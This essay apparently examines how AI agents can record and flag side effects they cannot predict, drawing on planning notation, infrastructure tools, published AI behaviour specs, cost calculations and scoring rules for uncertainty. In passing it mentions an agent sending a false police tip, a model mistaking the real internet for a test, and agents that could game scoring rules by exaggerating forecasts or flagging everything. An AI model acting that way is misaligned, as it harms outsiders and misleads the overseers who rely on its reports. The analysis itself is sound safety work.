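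In a further test of the two builds, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the second project's script in five ways. The policy based on the project's files correctly blocked three, but it allowed the other two, and both contacted the network. Someone reading the records for those two would have seen no network effect listed, and could not have known whether the check had ruled one out or failed to find one.

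The lemma doesn't show how often two cases look identical but need different decisions, and the researchers constructed this pair themselves. It also doesn't require the *agent* to supply the missing information. A separate program or a trial run could supply it, and in these experiments a program did. The agent is in a good position to report what it has and hasn't read, but the report helps only if it is true.

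### How to write down an unknown

In the records of Zhang and colleagues, each class of effect is either listed or not, so an entry such as "network" could mean that a connection is expected or only that nobody can rule one out. In the Vite example, a prediction based on general knowledge about install commands would have listed "network", although the run made no connection. The record needs a third value, "unknown", so that readers can tell such a guess from a firm forecast.

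Researchers who write planning software have had a notation for marking unpredictable effects for decades. Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* describes a planner called Cassandra, which can represent a drinks machine that sometimes fails for no apparent reason. Its description of using the machine contains the condition `(:unknown ?ok T)` for when a drink comes out and `(:unknown ?ok F)` for when it doesn't. `?ok` identifies the source of the uncertainty, and `T` or `F` identifies the outcome. As long as the drink is in stock, the machine keeps the money in both cases, so that effect needs no marker. The description therefore contains a firm prediction about the money and something like a flag about the drink.

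For Pryor and Collins, "unknown" is always relative to a particular planner at a particular time. A planner that knew how the machine worked might be able to predict when it would fail. So it helps to name the source of the uncertainty, because the reader may know something the planner doesn't. A colleague who has used the PDF converter for years might know which servers it contacts.

Cassandra needs a complete list of the sources of uncertainty and their possible outcomes. That list is easy to write for a drinks machine but not for an installer, whose effects nobody has listed. Cassandra's notation therefore lets an agent record that it can't tell whether something will happen, but doesn't help with effects the agent never considered.

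Balduccini and LeBlanc (2019), in *Action-Centered Information Retrieval*, use a marker that attaches to facts. They write u(f) for "it is unknown whether f is true". Their logic describes the effects of events, and they use it to find documents that might answer a question such as "Is John married?" Filing for divorce doesn't end a marriage immediately, so its effect could be written as

file_for_divorce **causes** u(married).

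In this logic, a complete description of a situation has to include exactly one of f, not-f or u(f) for every fact f under consideration. An approval form could likewise require "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each class of effect. A blank would then be an error instead of something the reader might take for "no".

Balduccini and LeBlanc also distinguish uncertainty that an event creates from uncertainty that already existed. After a story in which John reads a book, we don't know whether he is married, but his reading didn't create that uncertainty. Only the uncertainty that the action adds is relevant to a flag. The agent may not know whether the user's computer already has a virus, but it doesn't need to mention viruses before listing the files in a folder.

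In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to fill in a form before each action. The form has fields for the expected outcome and for whether the action is feasible, blocked or unknown. Another field, `critical_unknown`, must contain a description of an unknown or the word "null". The researchers count an unknown as critical if learning the answer would change what the agent should do next. This keeps the form short because the model doesn't have to list everything it is unsure about.

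A flag should treat an unknown as critical if the answer could change what the user wants the agent to do, even if it wouldn't change the agent's next step. For example, an agent asked only to produce a PDF might proceed the same way after learning that the converter copies documents to a remote server, but the user might object. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full EvoBelief system had a 66.4% success rate in ALFWorld, the household text game, compared with 42.5% for a version that could not use learned rules. Both versions used the same form, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model named the right unknowns.

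Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other cloud resources, enforces the distinction between predicted and unknown values. Before it changes anything, it shows the user a plan. Values that don't exist yet, such as the network address of a server that hasn't been created, appear in the plan as "(known after apply)". HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* requires the plug-in that prepares the plan to mark every value it cannot predict as unknown. After the change, each value that the plan gave as known must match the plan exactly, or the user gets an error. A value marked unknown may turn out to be anything of the right type. CloudFormation, a similar tool from Amazon Web Services, labels a change "Static" if it can determine the new value beforehand and "Dynamic" if it can do so only afterwards.

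We can use the same rule to make the coverage condition more precise. Divide R into F, the effects that the agent forecasts, and G, the effects that its flags cover. If an effect in F doesn't occur, the forecast was wrong. An effect in G may occur or not. The missed effects are those that occur but are in neither set:

missed effects = E(τ) \ (F ∪ G).

Moving an effect from F to G protects the agent from being wrong, so an agent might flag everything. Terraform plans have a similar problem. In *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, a developer on HashiCorp's forum looks for ways to reduce the number of unknown values in a plan. One setting fills in the old value instead, but the user gets an error if the value changes. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that lists two resources as changing when only one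 does, because the other depends on data that Terraform can read only during the change.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, can consult outside services before it accepts a change. The developer of such a service must declare whether calling it has side effects. According to Red Hat, older versions of this declaration accepted "Some" or "Unknown". Now the only permitted answers are that there are no side effects, or that there are none during a dry run, which is a rehearsal that saves nothing. This seems reasonable for developers, who can usually find the answer in their own code. An agent about to run an installer that someone else wrote often can't, so it would have to guess if it weren't allowed to answer "unknown".

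### Two flags for the PDF converter

An agent that is about to install the converter could write this:

> Installing this program may have unintended side effects, including changes to your system and possible privacy or security risks. Do you want to continue?

This is a bad flag because it is only a general disclaimer. It doesn't mention anything the agent looked at, and the user can only say yes or no to it. An approver who saw the same text for two different programs would be in the same position as the policy that received `npm run build` twice.

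A better version would be:

> I will download one file and run it with your permissions. I followed the short link, and it leads to the converter's own website. I can't tell whether the converter sends your documents to another computer, because its source code isn't published and its documentation doesn't mention this. A test run with the network off would show which addresses it tries to contact at first, but not what it does later. If a document is sent, you can't get it back. For the same reason, I can't tell which of your settings the installer changes. The test run would show what it changes during installation. If I back up your settings first, you can restore them.

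The first paragraph contains the forecast and the link's destination, which the agent has now checked. Each of the other two paragraphs is a flag with four parts: which effect the agent cannot predict, why it cannot, what would help resolve the uncertainty, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

The agent should name the most specific *effect* that it can't rule out and that the user might mind. "The converter may contact other computers" would be true but too general, because many harmless programs do that to look for updates, and most users care about what happens to their documents. If the agent can't narrow the effect down, it can name the source instead.

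The *reason* shows the user what the agent has already checked and how far to trust its forecast. For example, makers of tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that these labels are only advisory. An agent that relies on such a label would be more honest to write "The maker describes this tool as read-only, but I haven't checked" than "This tool changes nothing."

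The third part, *what would settle it*, gives the user an alternative to accepting or refusing. It should include the limits of the proposed test, since a user told only that a test run is possible might take a clean result as proof that the converter is safe. Wu and colleagues similarly instruct a model that reviews the results of a trial run not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof of safety.

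The six classes leave out *whether anyone can undo the effect*, which is the main difference between the two flags here. A backup makes the settings much less worrying, but it can't recall a document that has left the computer. The automatic rollback that Wu and colleagues built has the same limit, because it restores files inside the sandbox and can't reverse anything that has left it.

The whole message is more than 100 words, which may be too long for a small approval window. Wu and colleagues also limit the length of the report their software gives the reviewing model. When a report is too long, the software groups or summarises the details of what happened but keeps the explicit uncertainties and a count of what it left out. An agent could do the same and cut the sentence about the website before the one about the documents.

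None of the systems above records all four parts together, so it is still unknown whether approvers would make better decisions with them. But people can use the message to check afterwards what the agent warned about. The first flag would cover the converter sending documents abroad, but if the converter used the computer's processor all night to mine cryptocurrency, that would be a missed effect.

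## When to investigate, flag, ask or stop

The longer flag for the PDF converter takes perhaps half a minute to read, and somebody has to be there to read it. A flag like that is worth reading when a program might send private documents to another computer, but it would be absurd for a command that lists the files in a folder. An agent that can't predict an effect therefore has to choose whether to investigate further, flag the problem and continue, ask and wait for an answer, or stop. AI developers have published some rules about this choice.

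### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy", which settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as time or money spent) and when the agent must pause. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields for the allowed tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, constraints on the tools, and free-text details. Every scope also has a timer, and when it runs out the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

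In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the flights, hotel and transfers it intends to book, proposes a $4,000 budget, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. This is close to an effect forecast, and the user can object to the assumption before the agent acts on it. But the assumption is about what the user wants rather than what the bookings will cause. The record has no field for effects the agent can't predict, though an agent could put them under the further details.

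Under a second rule, "Control and communicate side effects", an agent acting within the scope should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer actions that it can easily undo without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it might back up the current state or do a dry run. It should also consider whether a tool and its destination are trustworthy, which would apply to the converter's short link. In OpenAI's model answer to a request to delete old promotional e-mails, the assistant warns that mistakes could be hard to undo and offers to archive the messages instead.

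With the converter, an agent following these rules would probably back up the user's settings and do a trial run, but it wouldn't necessarily flag anything. An agent can foresee most of the side effects that OpenAI lists, such as purchases, sent e-mails and deleted files. If the right trade-off between side effects, cost, speed and quality is still uncertain, the agent should make reasonable assumptions and avoid "significant unapproved risks". It should also state its assumptions, as appropriate, when the user's intent is unclear. But it might write "I assumed that the converter works offline" only in its final answer, when the documents may already have left the computer. The rule on side effects doesn't require the agent to list, before acting, the effects it could not predict.

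OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), describes two changes to the rule on side effects. The rule has moved from the "Root" level, which no user or developer can override, to the "User" level, which an explicit instruction can override. An agent also now needs "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow.

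The requirement for specific permission comes closer to requiring flags, because people can't specifically permit an effect that nobody has mentioned. But the agent has to recognise the effect first, and it isn't clear whether a 3% chance of a serious effect would require permission. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports more guidance on side effects. According to its summary, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and minimising harm means accounting for *foreseeable* consequences. Neither report describes a duty to list unforeseeable consequences.

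Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move to the User level, but adds that, according to Anthropic's Opus model, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. A related instruction, still at the Root level, says the model must treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This would help prevent the mistake described earlier, in which an Anthropic research model mistook the real internet for a replica. An agent that follows the instruction can decide what to flag without first working out whether its environment is real.

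OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so it doesn't present this guidance as a description of what they already do. The article calls the guidance on side effects a rubric, a list of considerations that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly and well. That leaves the model to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

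Anthropic relies even more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the new Spec has widened the contrast. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile. On long tasks, where waiting wastes time, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. This is good advice about when to pause, but it includes little on what Claude should tell the person about effects it can't predict.

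### Putting a cost on each choice

"Worth its cost" can be made more precise. Let p be the probability that an action does harm, and L the cost of that harm. A precaution costs c and prevents a share s of the bad cases. The expected cost of taking the precaution and then, if nothing turns up, going ahead is

c + (1 − s) × p × L.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the converter has a 3% chance of doing harm that would lose the user 200 minutes. Proceeding silently loses 0.03 × 200 = 6 minutes on average. Inspecting the converter takes 2 minutes and removes 90% of the risk, for an expected total of 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 minutes. Asking a person takes 3 minutes and stops two thirds of the bad cases, for an expected total of 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The agent could also switch to a safe but clumsier program, which adds 10 minutes.

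The last column of the table covers irreversible harm. For example, if the converter leaks a confidential contract, the loss might be 20,000 minutes, or about eight weeks of full-time work.

| Choice | Cost of the choice itself | Bad cases prevented | Total if harm costs 200 minutes | Total if harm costs 20,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | 0 | None | 6 | 600 |
| Inspect | 2 | 90% | 2.6 | 62 |
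| Ask a person | 3 | Two thirds | 5 | 203 |
| Inspect, then ask | 5 | About 97% | 5.2 | 25 |
| Stop and use the other program | 10 | All | 10 | 10 |

If the harm can be repaired, inspecting leads to the smallest loss and stopping to the largest, but stopping leads to the smallest loss when the harm is permanent. If there were no other program and stopping meant missing a deadline worth two hours, the agent should inspect the converter and then ask, because that would lose 25 minutes and stopping would lose 120.

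If the agent can't inspect the program, the two rows with inspection no longer apply. Asking is then best for the repairable harm, though only by a minute, and stopping is still best for the irreversible one.

A backup, by contrast, reduces L. If backing up the user's settings takes 1 minute and cuts the repair time from 200 minutes to 20, the total is 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, less than for any choice in the table. This supports OpenAI's preference for reversible actions. But a backup would not reduce the harm from a leaked contract.

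### What the calculation leaves out

The agent doesn't know that the risk is 3%, but it doesn't need an exact figure. A precaution is worth taking if c is less than s × p × L. For a loss of 200 minutes, inspecting is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 1.1%, and asking once it exceeds 2.25%. Suppose the agent knows only that the risk is between 0.5% and 10%. Inspecting wastes 1.1 minutes on average if the risk is 0.5%, while not inspecting loses 16 minutes on average if the risk is 10%. So a very uncertain agent should usually inspect, as long as inspection takes so little time.

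The figure for asking also depends on the person being able to do something useful with the question. If the prompt contains only the command, the person might stop only a third of the bad cases instead of two thirds. Asking would then take up 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, more than proceeding silently. With these numbers, a prompt is worse than no prompt if the person stops fewer than half of the bad cases. Whether asking is worthwhile could therefore depend on whether the flag contains specific information.

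People also refuse harmless actions, and each refusal means the user has to spend 10 minutes with the other program. Once people refuse about 8% of harmless installers, asking takes more time on average than proceeding silently. At the 61.8% rate of false blocks that Wu and colleagues found with predicted effects, wrongly refused installers would add about 6 minutes to the average time that asking takes.

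An agent can also post a flag and carry on without waiting for a reply. This interrupts the user less, but protects them only if they read the flag before the harm occurs. It might work well for a clean-up of old files that will start in an hour, but hardly at all for an installer that finishes in ten seconds. When an action is fast and its effect is irreversible, the agent should wait for an answer.

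A more serious problem is that the calculation adds everyone's expected losses together. Anthropic's agent that sent a false tip to the police may have saved a step in its task, but an officer would have had to deal with the result. If an action saves one person 6 minutes and loses another 5, the calculation supports going ahead, even though the second person never agreed to it. OpenAI's new requirement for permission partly addresses this by treating harm to others separately. But the user gives that permission, not the people affected, so an agent should probably be more cautious about effects on outsiders than the calculation suggests.

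### Unknowns that would change the decision

Much of what an agent doesn't know about an installer has no bearing on what it should do next. The agent may not know which temporary folder the installer will use, but the user would want the converter regardless. EvoBelief's form has a field only for *decision-critical* unknowns, those whose answers would change the next step.

The current Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. The new details might come from the supplier or from a fraudster, and the agent should pay only if they come from the supplier, so it is critical to ask. The agent needn't ask why this month's bill arrived a day late if it would pay whatever the reason.

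We can calculate how much an answer is worth, which decision theorists call the value of information. In the invented example with repairable harm, suppose the agent can only install the converter, losing 6 minutes on average, or use the other program, losing 10 minutes. Without more information, it should install the converter. Suppose someone could tell it for certain whether this converter is harmful. In 97% of cases it would install the converter and lose no time, and in the other 3% it would use the other program and lose 10 minutes. The average loss would fall to 0.3 minutes, so the answer is worth 5.7 minutes, and the agent shouldn't spend longer than that getting it. Information about the temporary folder is worth nothing, because the agent would make the same choice whatever it learned.

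However, considering each unknown separately can lead to mistakes. Suppose harm occurs only if the converter sends documents to another computer (20% probability) *and* the documents are confidential (15%). If these are independent, the chance of harm is again 3%. Suppose also that the other program is now so clumsy that using it takes 45 minutes.

If the agent learns only that the converter sends documents, the expected harm is 15% of 200 minutes, or 30 minutes. If it learns only that the documents are confidential, the expected harm is 20% of 200 minutes, or 40 minutes. Both are less than 45 minutes, so in either case it should still install the converter. But if it learns both facts, the harm is a certain 200 minutes, and it should switch. An agent that considered each question separately would call neither critical and mention neither. It should group the unknowns that could combine to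 cause one harm.

In this case, the agent can also ask the user whether the documents are confidential, which the user can answer in a few seconds. If they aren't, nobody needs to find out what the converter sends. If they are, the agent can investigate the converter or stop. KIberblick reports that OpenAI wants its models to disclose an assumption or ask when a case is unclear, sensitive or expensive. Asking about facts that only the user has is a good use of that rule, but asking what an undocumented installer does would probably waste the user's time.

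### Letting an agent quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents can stop. They ran 12 language models in ToolEmu, a test environment where another language model simulates the tools, so a reckless action harms nobody. They then explicitly told the agents to quit when they weren't confident they could continue safely.

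These instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 3. Proprietary models gained more in safety, at 0.64. The improvement in safety is well worth the small loss of helpfulness and the few sentences added to the prompt.

It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to flags. An agent can quit without saying which effect it couldn't predict, so the study doesn't show whether the agents had noticed a particular gap or had only become more cautious. ToolEmu also uses a model to simulate the tools, so an effect occurs only if that model predicts it, whereas a real installer can change something that nobody expected. The experiment is therefore weakest for the effects that an agent is least likely to consider.

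The scores also can't be converted into minutes, so they don't show whether the agents quit at the right times. An average over tasks would hide the difference between refusing to install an obscure converter, which might please a user, and giving up on a tax return an hour before the deadline, which might make the same user furious.

An agent that stops partway through a task could leave the user worse off than if it had finished, for example if it has deleted the user's old settings but not yet written the new ones. OpenAI asks agents to prepare, before they take irreversible steps, for the possibility that the plan fails or someone shuts the system down halfway. Before an agent takes the first step it can't undo, it should therefore look for reasons to stop.

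### Why not just use a sandbox?

A good sandbox seems to make most of this unnecessary. If the converter runs without a network connection and can write to only one folder, it can't send the documents anywhere or change which program opens e-mail attachments. This is true even if the agent never considered those effects and so couldn't have flagged them. A sandbox also works when the agent's forecast is wrong or the agent is lying.

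Containment can also take little time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sandbox is already set up and prevents 95% of the harm, but one converter in five won't work inside it, and each failure loses the user 10 minutes. For the repairable harm, the expected loss is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 minutes, slightly less than the 2.6 minutes for inspection, and the agent doesn't have to interrupt anyone. Where a suitable sandbox exists, an agent should normally use it before asking a person.

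But somebody has to choose the sandbox's restrictions. The converter must be able to read the user's documents, and whether that is dangerous depends on what else it can do, above all whether it can use the network. If the sandbox protects the system files but leaves the network on, the converter could finish its job and also send every page to another computer. A flag such as "I can't tell whether this program sends documents to another computer" can help with the choice, because it gives a reason to turn the network off or to try the converter first on a document with nothing private in it.

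The scope of autonomy in the Model Spec has the same limitation. A $4,000 spending limit stops an agent from spending $5,000, but not from sending the user's passport number to a dubious hotel. Someone has to think of that risk and add a constraint against it.

One answer is to block everything and then allow only what the task needs. This is a sound way to begin and prevents many effects that nobody thought of, but the agent will soon ask for an exception. If the converter fails with the network off, someone must decide whether to turn the network on, which still depends on where the documents will go. The failure shows that the converter tried to use the network, but not why. A person who sees only "Allow network access?" has too little information to decide, and so does an automatic reviewer like the one that Trębacz and colleagues use for requests to leave the sandbox.

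A sandbox can also be open when everyone believes it is closed, as in the security exercises that Anthropic reported on in September 2026. An agent that can't verify that its sandbox is closed could flag this, and an engineer could check the setting in about a minute.

Developers don't seem to treat containment as a complete answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxing, which it places in the research stage, alongside alignment, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Once a model is working for customers, much of its value comes from changing things outside the sandbox. An agent can't pay a real bill inside a closed test environment, and sending a test e-mail there can't show what the real recipient will do.

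## How to score a statement that an effect cannot be predicted

If an agent forecasts that the PDF converter will not contact other computers, one connection proves it wrong. If the agent instead writes, "I can't tell whether the converter contacts other computers," the statement may be right whether or not the converter connects, because the agent may have had no way to tell. No single outcome can refute such a statement, so an evaluator needs either many cases or independent knowledge of what the agent could have found out.

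### A probability for each effect

The evaluator could ask for a probability instead of a flag and grade it with the Brier score, where lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models state their confidence, defines this score as the average of (p − y)². For side effects, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that converters like this one contact other computers 30% of the time. The expected loss from reporting p is

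0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

If an agent believes an effect has a 30% chance of occurring, its expected loss under the Brier score is smallest, at 0.21, when it reports 30%. If it reports 5% to make the program look safer, its expected loss rises to 0.2725, and if it reports 60% to cover itself, the expected loss rises to 0.30. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because an agent always minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it believes.

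Yet the agent that reports 5% scores better in the 70% of cases where the converter makes no connection, with a loss of 0.0025 against the honest agent's 0.09. It does worse on average only because of the other 30%, where its loss is 0.9025 against the honest agent's 0.49. An evaluator would need about 54 similar installers before the average difference reached twice its standard error. Rare effects would require many more, about 1,600 to tell an honest 1% from a false 0%.

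The evaluator also has to choose which effects to score. If 99 effects out of 100 are trivial, such as whether the clock will keep running, a false assurance about the hundredth adds less than 0.01 to the average score. The agent should not be able to skip the hard ones. *ConfidenceBench* scores a refusal on its four-choice questions as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on difficult questions look better than they are. If an agent gives no prediction for a side effect, the evaluator could use the rate at which similar programs have that effect.

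Many researchers report calibration error instead. An agent is calibrated if the effects to which it gives a 30% chance occur 30% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts n forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of effects that occurred:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |average forecast in bin k − share that occurred in bin k|,

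where n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can get an ECE of zero by giving the overall rate every time, even if it cannot tell one program from another. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example with two equally common situations, where the event happens 20% of the time in one and 80% in the other. An agent that reports the true figures and an agent that always says 50% both have an ECE of zero, but the first has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 and the second 0.25.

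Grouping predictions into bins can also hide errors. An installer with a 1% risk and one with a 9% risk fall into the same bin, so an agent that swapped the two figures would still look calibrated if the two kinds of installer were equally common. This matters for side effects because most of the important probabilities are low.

### Forecasts that change along the way

An agent may revise its forecast several times before it acts. Raghu and colleagues show that scoring the average of these forecasts can reward exaggeration. Suppose the agent honestly starts at 50% and, after reading the documentation, moves to either 70% or 30%. The average is then 60% or 40%, which is a worse forecast than its latest one. If the agent exaggerates its second report to 90% or 10%, the average becomes 70% or 30% and its score improves. They propose scoring each report separately and adding the scores with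 fixed weights, so that an agent gets the best expected score only by being truthful at every step.

The test used one model, Gemma 4 31B, on four benchmarks covering question answering, customer service and online shopping. At each step, the model stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task. In 201 finished customer-service runs from Tau2-Bench, most of these probabilities were close to 90%, 95% or 100%.

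Raghu and colleagues then rescaled the model's figures to fit the actual success rates. AUROC, the probability that a successful run gets a higher figure than a failed one, changed by only 0.010. The logarithmic score, another proper score, improved by 5.67, going from 5.66 worse than giving the average success rate every time to 0.008 better. So the stated confidence was far too high, and even when corrected it was almost no help in predicting which runs would succeed.

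Raghu and colleagues also describe a family of scores with two adjustable parameters, α and β. Adapted to side effects, the losses are

- ∫ c^(α−1) (1−c)^β dc from p to 1, if the effect occurs;
- ∫ c^α (1−c)^(β−1) dc from 0 to p, if it doesn't.

With α = β = 1, these are half the usual Brier losses. Other values treat the two kinds of mistake differently, but truthful reporting remains the best policy for any positive α and β. One version they tried has α = 2 and β = 4. By their formulas, giving 0% to something that happens then costs 1/30, and giving 100% to something that doesn't happen costs 1/60. This suits side effects, because a false assurance is usually worse than a false alarm. (Raghu and colleagues describe α < β as a way to punish overconfidence about *success*. With success as the event, though, the maximum losses point the other way.)

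Raghu and colleagues' most useful result for side effects concerns outcomes that nobody observes. In the shopping benchmark, 145 of 308 usable runs hit a step limit before finishing. The simplest approach is to count these runs as failures, but they prove that the best report is then the probability that the agent succeeds *and* the evaluator sees the success. When they restarted 87 stopped runs from a question-answering benchmark, the estimated chance of success averaged 24%, so these were not all failures.

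Likewise, if the converter has a 30% chance of contacting a server, but the monitoring software detects only half of such connections and the evaluator counts undetected ones as absent, the agent would score best by reporting 15%, which understates the risk. Raghu and colleagues have a better method, which weights each unobserved outcome by its estimated probability. But it assumes that the reason an outcome was missed gives no further information about that outcome, which is false when a program hides its connections from monitoring software.

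Their experiments scored task success, not side effects. They also advise against using the score as the only reward in reinforcement learning, because an agent could raise its score by changing which situations it gets into.

### Points for declining to forecast

A probability forces the agent to produce a number even when it has little to go on. Abstention scoring lets it decline. A correct forecast earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I can't predict this" earns 0. If the agent has probability p of being right, forecasting earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if

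p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 4, the agent should forecast only if it is more than 80% confident. At 85% it would gain 0.25 points on average by forecasting, and at 70% it would lose 0.5.

A penalty of 4 is too small for serious effects. An agent that is 97% sure the converter is harmless scores best by forecasting "no harm", although a user might well want to know about a 3% risk. To make the agent flag any risk above 2%, the penalty for a wrong "no harm" has to be 49 points, while the penalty for a wrong "this will cause harm" can be much smaller. The evaluator therefore needs to set penalties separately for different effects and for each direction of error.

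The scoring also needs a rule for effects the agent doesn't mention. On a quiz, a blank counts as an abstention, but readers of an effect forecast may take a blank for "no". It makes sense to give 0 points only when the agent explicitly says it cannot predict an effect, and to score a blank as a forecast of no effect.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions to indicate when a guess is worthwhile. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected abstention, while the stated threshold had almost no effect. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold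 from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

Telling models with 3 to 8 billion parameters how likely a candidate answer was to be correct barely helped, even though they then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. In Moon's test, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. According to Moon, four frontier models in earlier work did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

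To test whether an agent is weighing the risks when it flags effects as unpredictable, an evaluator can change the penalty for wrong forecasts and see whether the flags change. This is a better check than counting flags, because an agent can flag many effects without weighing the risks. An agent whose beliefs stay the same should never flag an effect at a low penalty and then forecast it at a higher one.

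The agent could instead give a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. This makes the decisions consistent, but the probabilities still have to be right. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of questions and applied the adjustment to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering the words "I abstain". For side effects, an adjustment based on package installations might fail in the same way on e-mail or payments. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, notes more generally that the rule provides an incentive but can't ensure that a model accurately estimates its own chance of being right.

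### Counting what the agent missed

Both methods described so far need a list of effects drawn up in advance. In coverage scoring, the evaluator instead records the effects after the action runs and counts the ones the agent missed. This can catch effects that nobody thought to ask about, such as a changed e-mail setting.

An agent could avoid missing any effect by flagging everything, so each flag must carry a penalty. In an invented example, an agent runs 100 commands and can flag any of the six classes of effect described earlier for each command. Ten of the commands each have one effect that the agent did not forecast. The penalty is 1 point per flag.

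| Agent's policy | Flags | Missed effects | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 10 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Flags 15 doubtful effects | 15 | 2 | 55 | 2,015 |
| Flags everything | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

If an agent loses one point for each flag and 20 for each missed effect, flagging an effect raises its expected score when the effect's probability is above 5%. If a miss loses 1,000 points, the threshold drops to 0.1%. So when the penalty for a miss is large enough, an agent can still score best by flagging everything. A fixed penalty per flag probably makes that policy look better than it is, because each additional flag also makes people less likely to read the others.

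The agent could also save points by writing a single very broad flag, such as "The computer may change". Deducting points for each class the flag covers would prevent this, but the agent could still write a vague flag within one class. It might be better to base the deduction on how many ordinary, harmless commands the flag would fit equally well.

Forecasts need a penalty as well, or the agent will list every effect as expected. One strict approach gives credit only if the agent's list matches the actual effects exactly. By this standard, the program that Zhang and colleagues built to read project files was right for 13 of 17 workflows, compared with 9 of 17 for predictions from the command alone. Exact matching penalizes both omissions and additions, but it penalizes omitting a temporary file as heavily as omitting a network connection.

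Coverage scoring can only count the effects that monitoring detects. If nobody detects that the converter sent a document abroad, the agent still gets a full score.

### Known odds and plain ignorance

Imagine two converters. The maker of the first has announced that it collects usage statistics from a random 30% of installations. The second either always contacts a server or never does. The agent doesn't know which, but 30% of similar programs do. For each converter, the agent should report a 30% chance that it contacts a server, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Reading the source code could settle the question for the second converter, but no amount of reading will improve the forecast for the first.

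Statisticians call the uncertainty about the first converter aleatoric (due to chance) and the uncertainty about the second epistemic (due to lack of knowledge). If θ is the true rate at which a particular converter contacts a server, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ.

The first part comes from chance and the second from ignorance. For the converter with the announced rate, θ is known to be 0.3, so the chance part is 0.21 and the ignorance part is 0. For the other converter, θ is either 0 or 1, so the chance part is 0 and the ignorance part is 0.21.

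A single probability doesn't show whether a forecaster knows the odds or is ignorant of them. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) illustrates this with a die. Someone who knows nothing about the die and someone who is sure it is fair are in nearly opposite situations, and it would be strange for both to report the same thing. An agent could instead report a lower and an upper probability, such as "between 0% and 100%, though 30% of similar programs do this". *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) studies forecasters who express their ignorance by reporting a set of probability distributions.

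It is hard to reward an agent for being honest about the range. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss function that rewards honest reports of ignorance the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. The two converters help show why. Whatever the agent reports, a score that depends only on the report and one outcome has the same expected value for both converters, because each has a 30% chance of making a connection. The score therefore can't favour "I know the odds" for one and "I have no idea" for the other.

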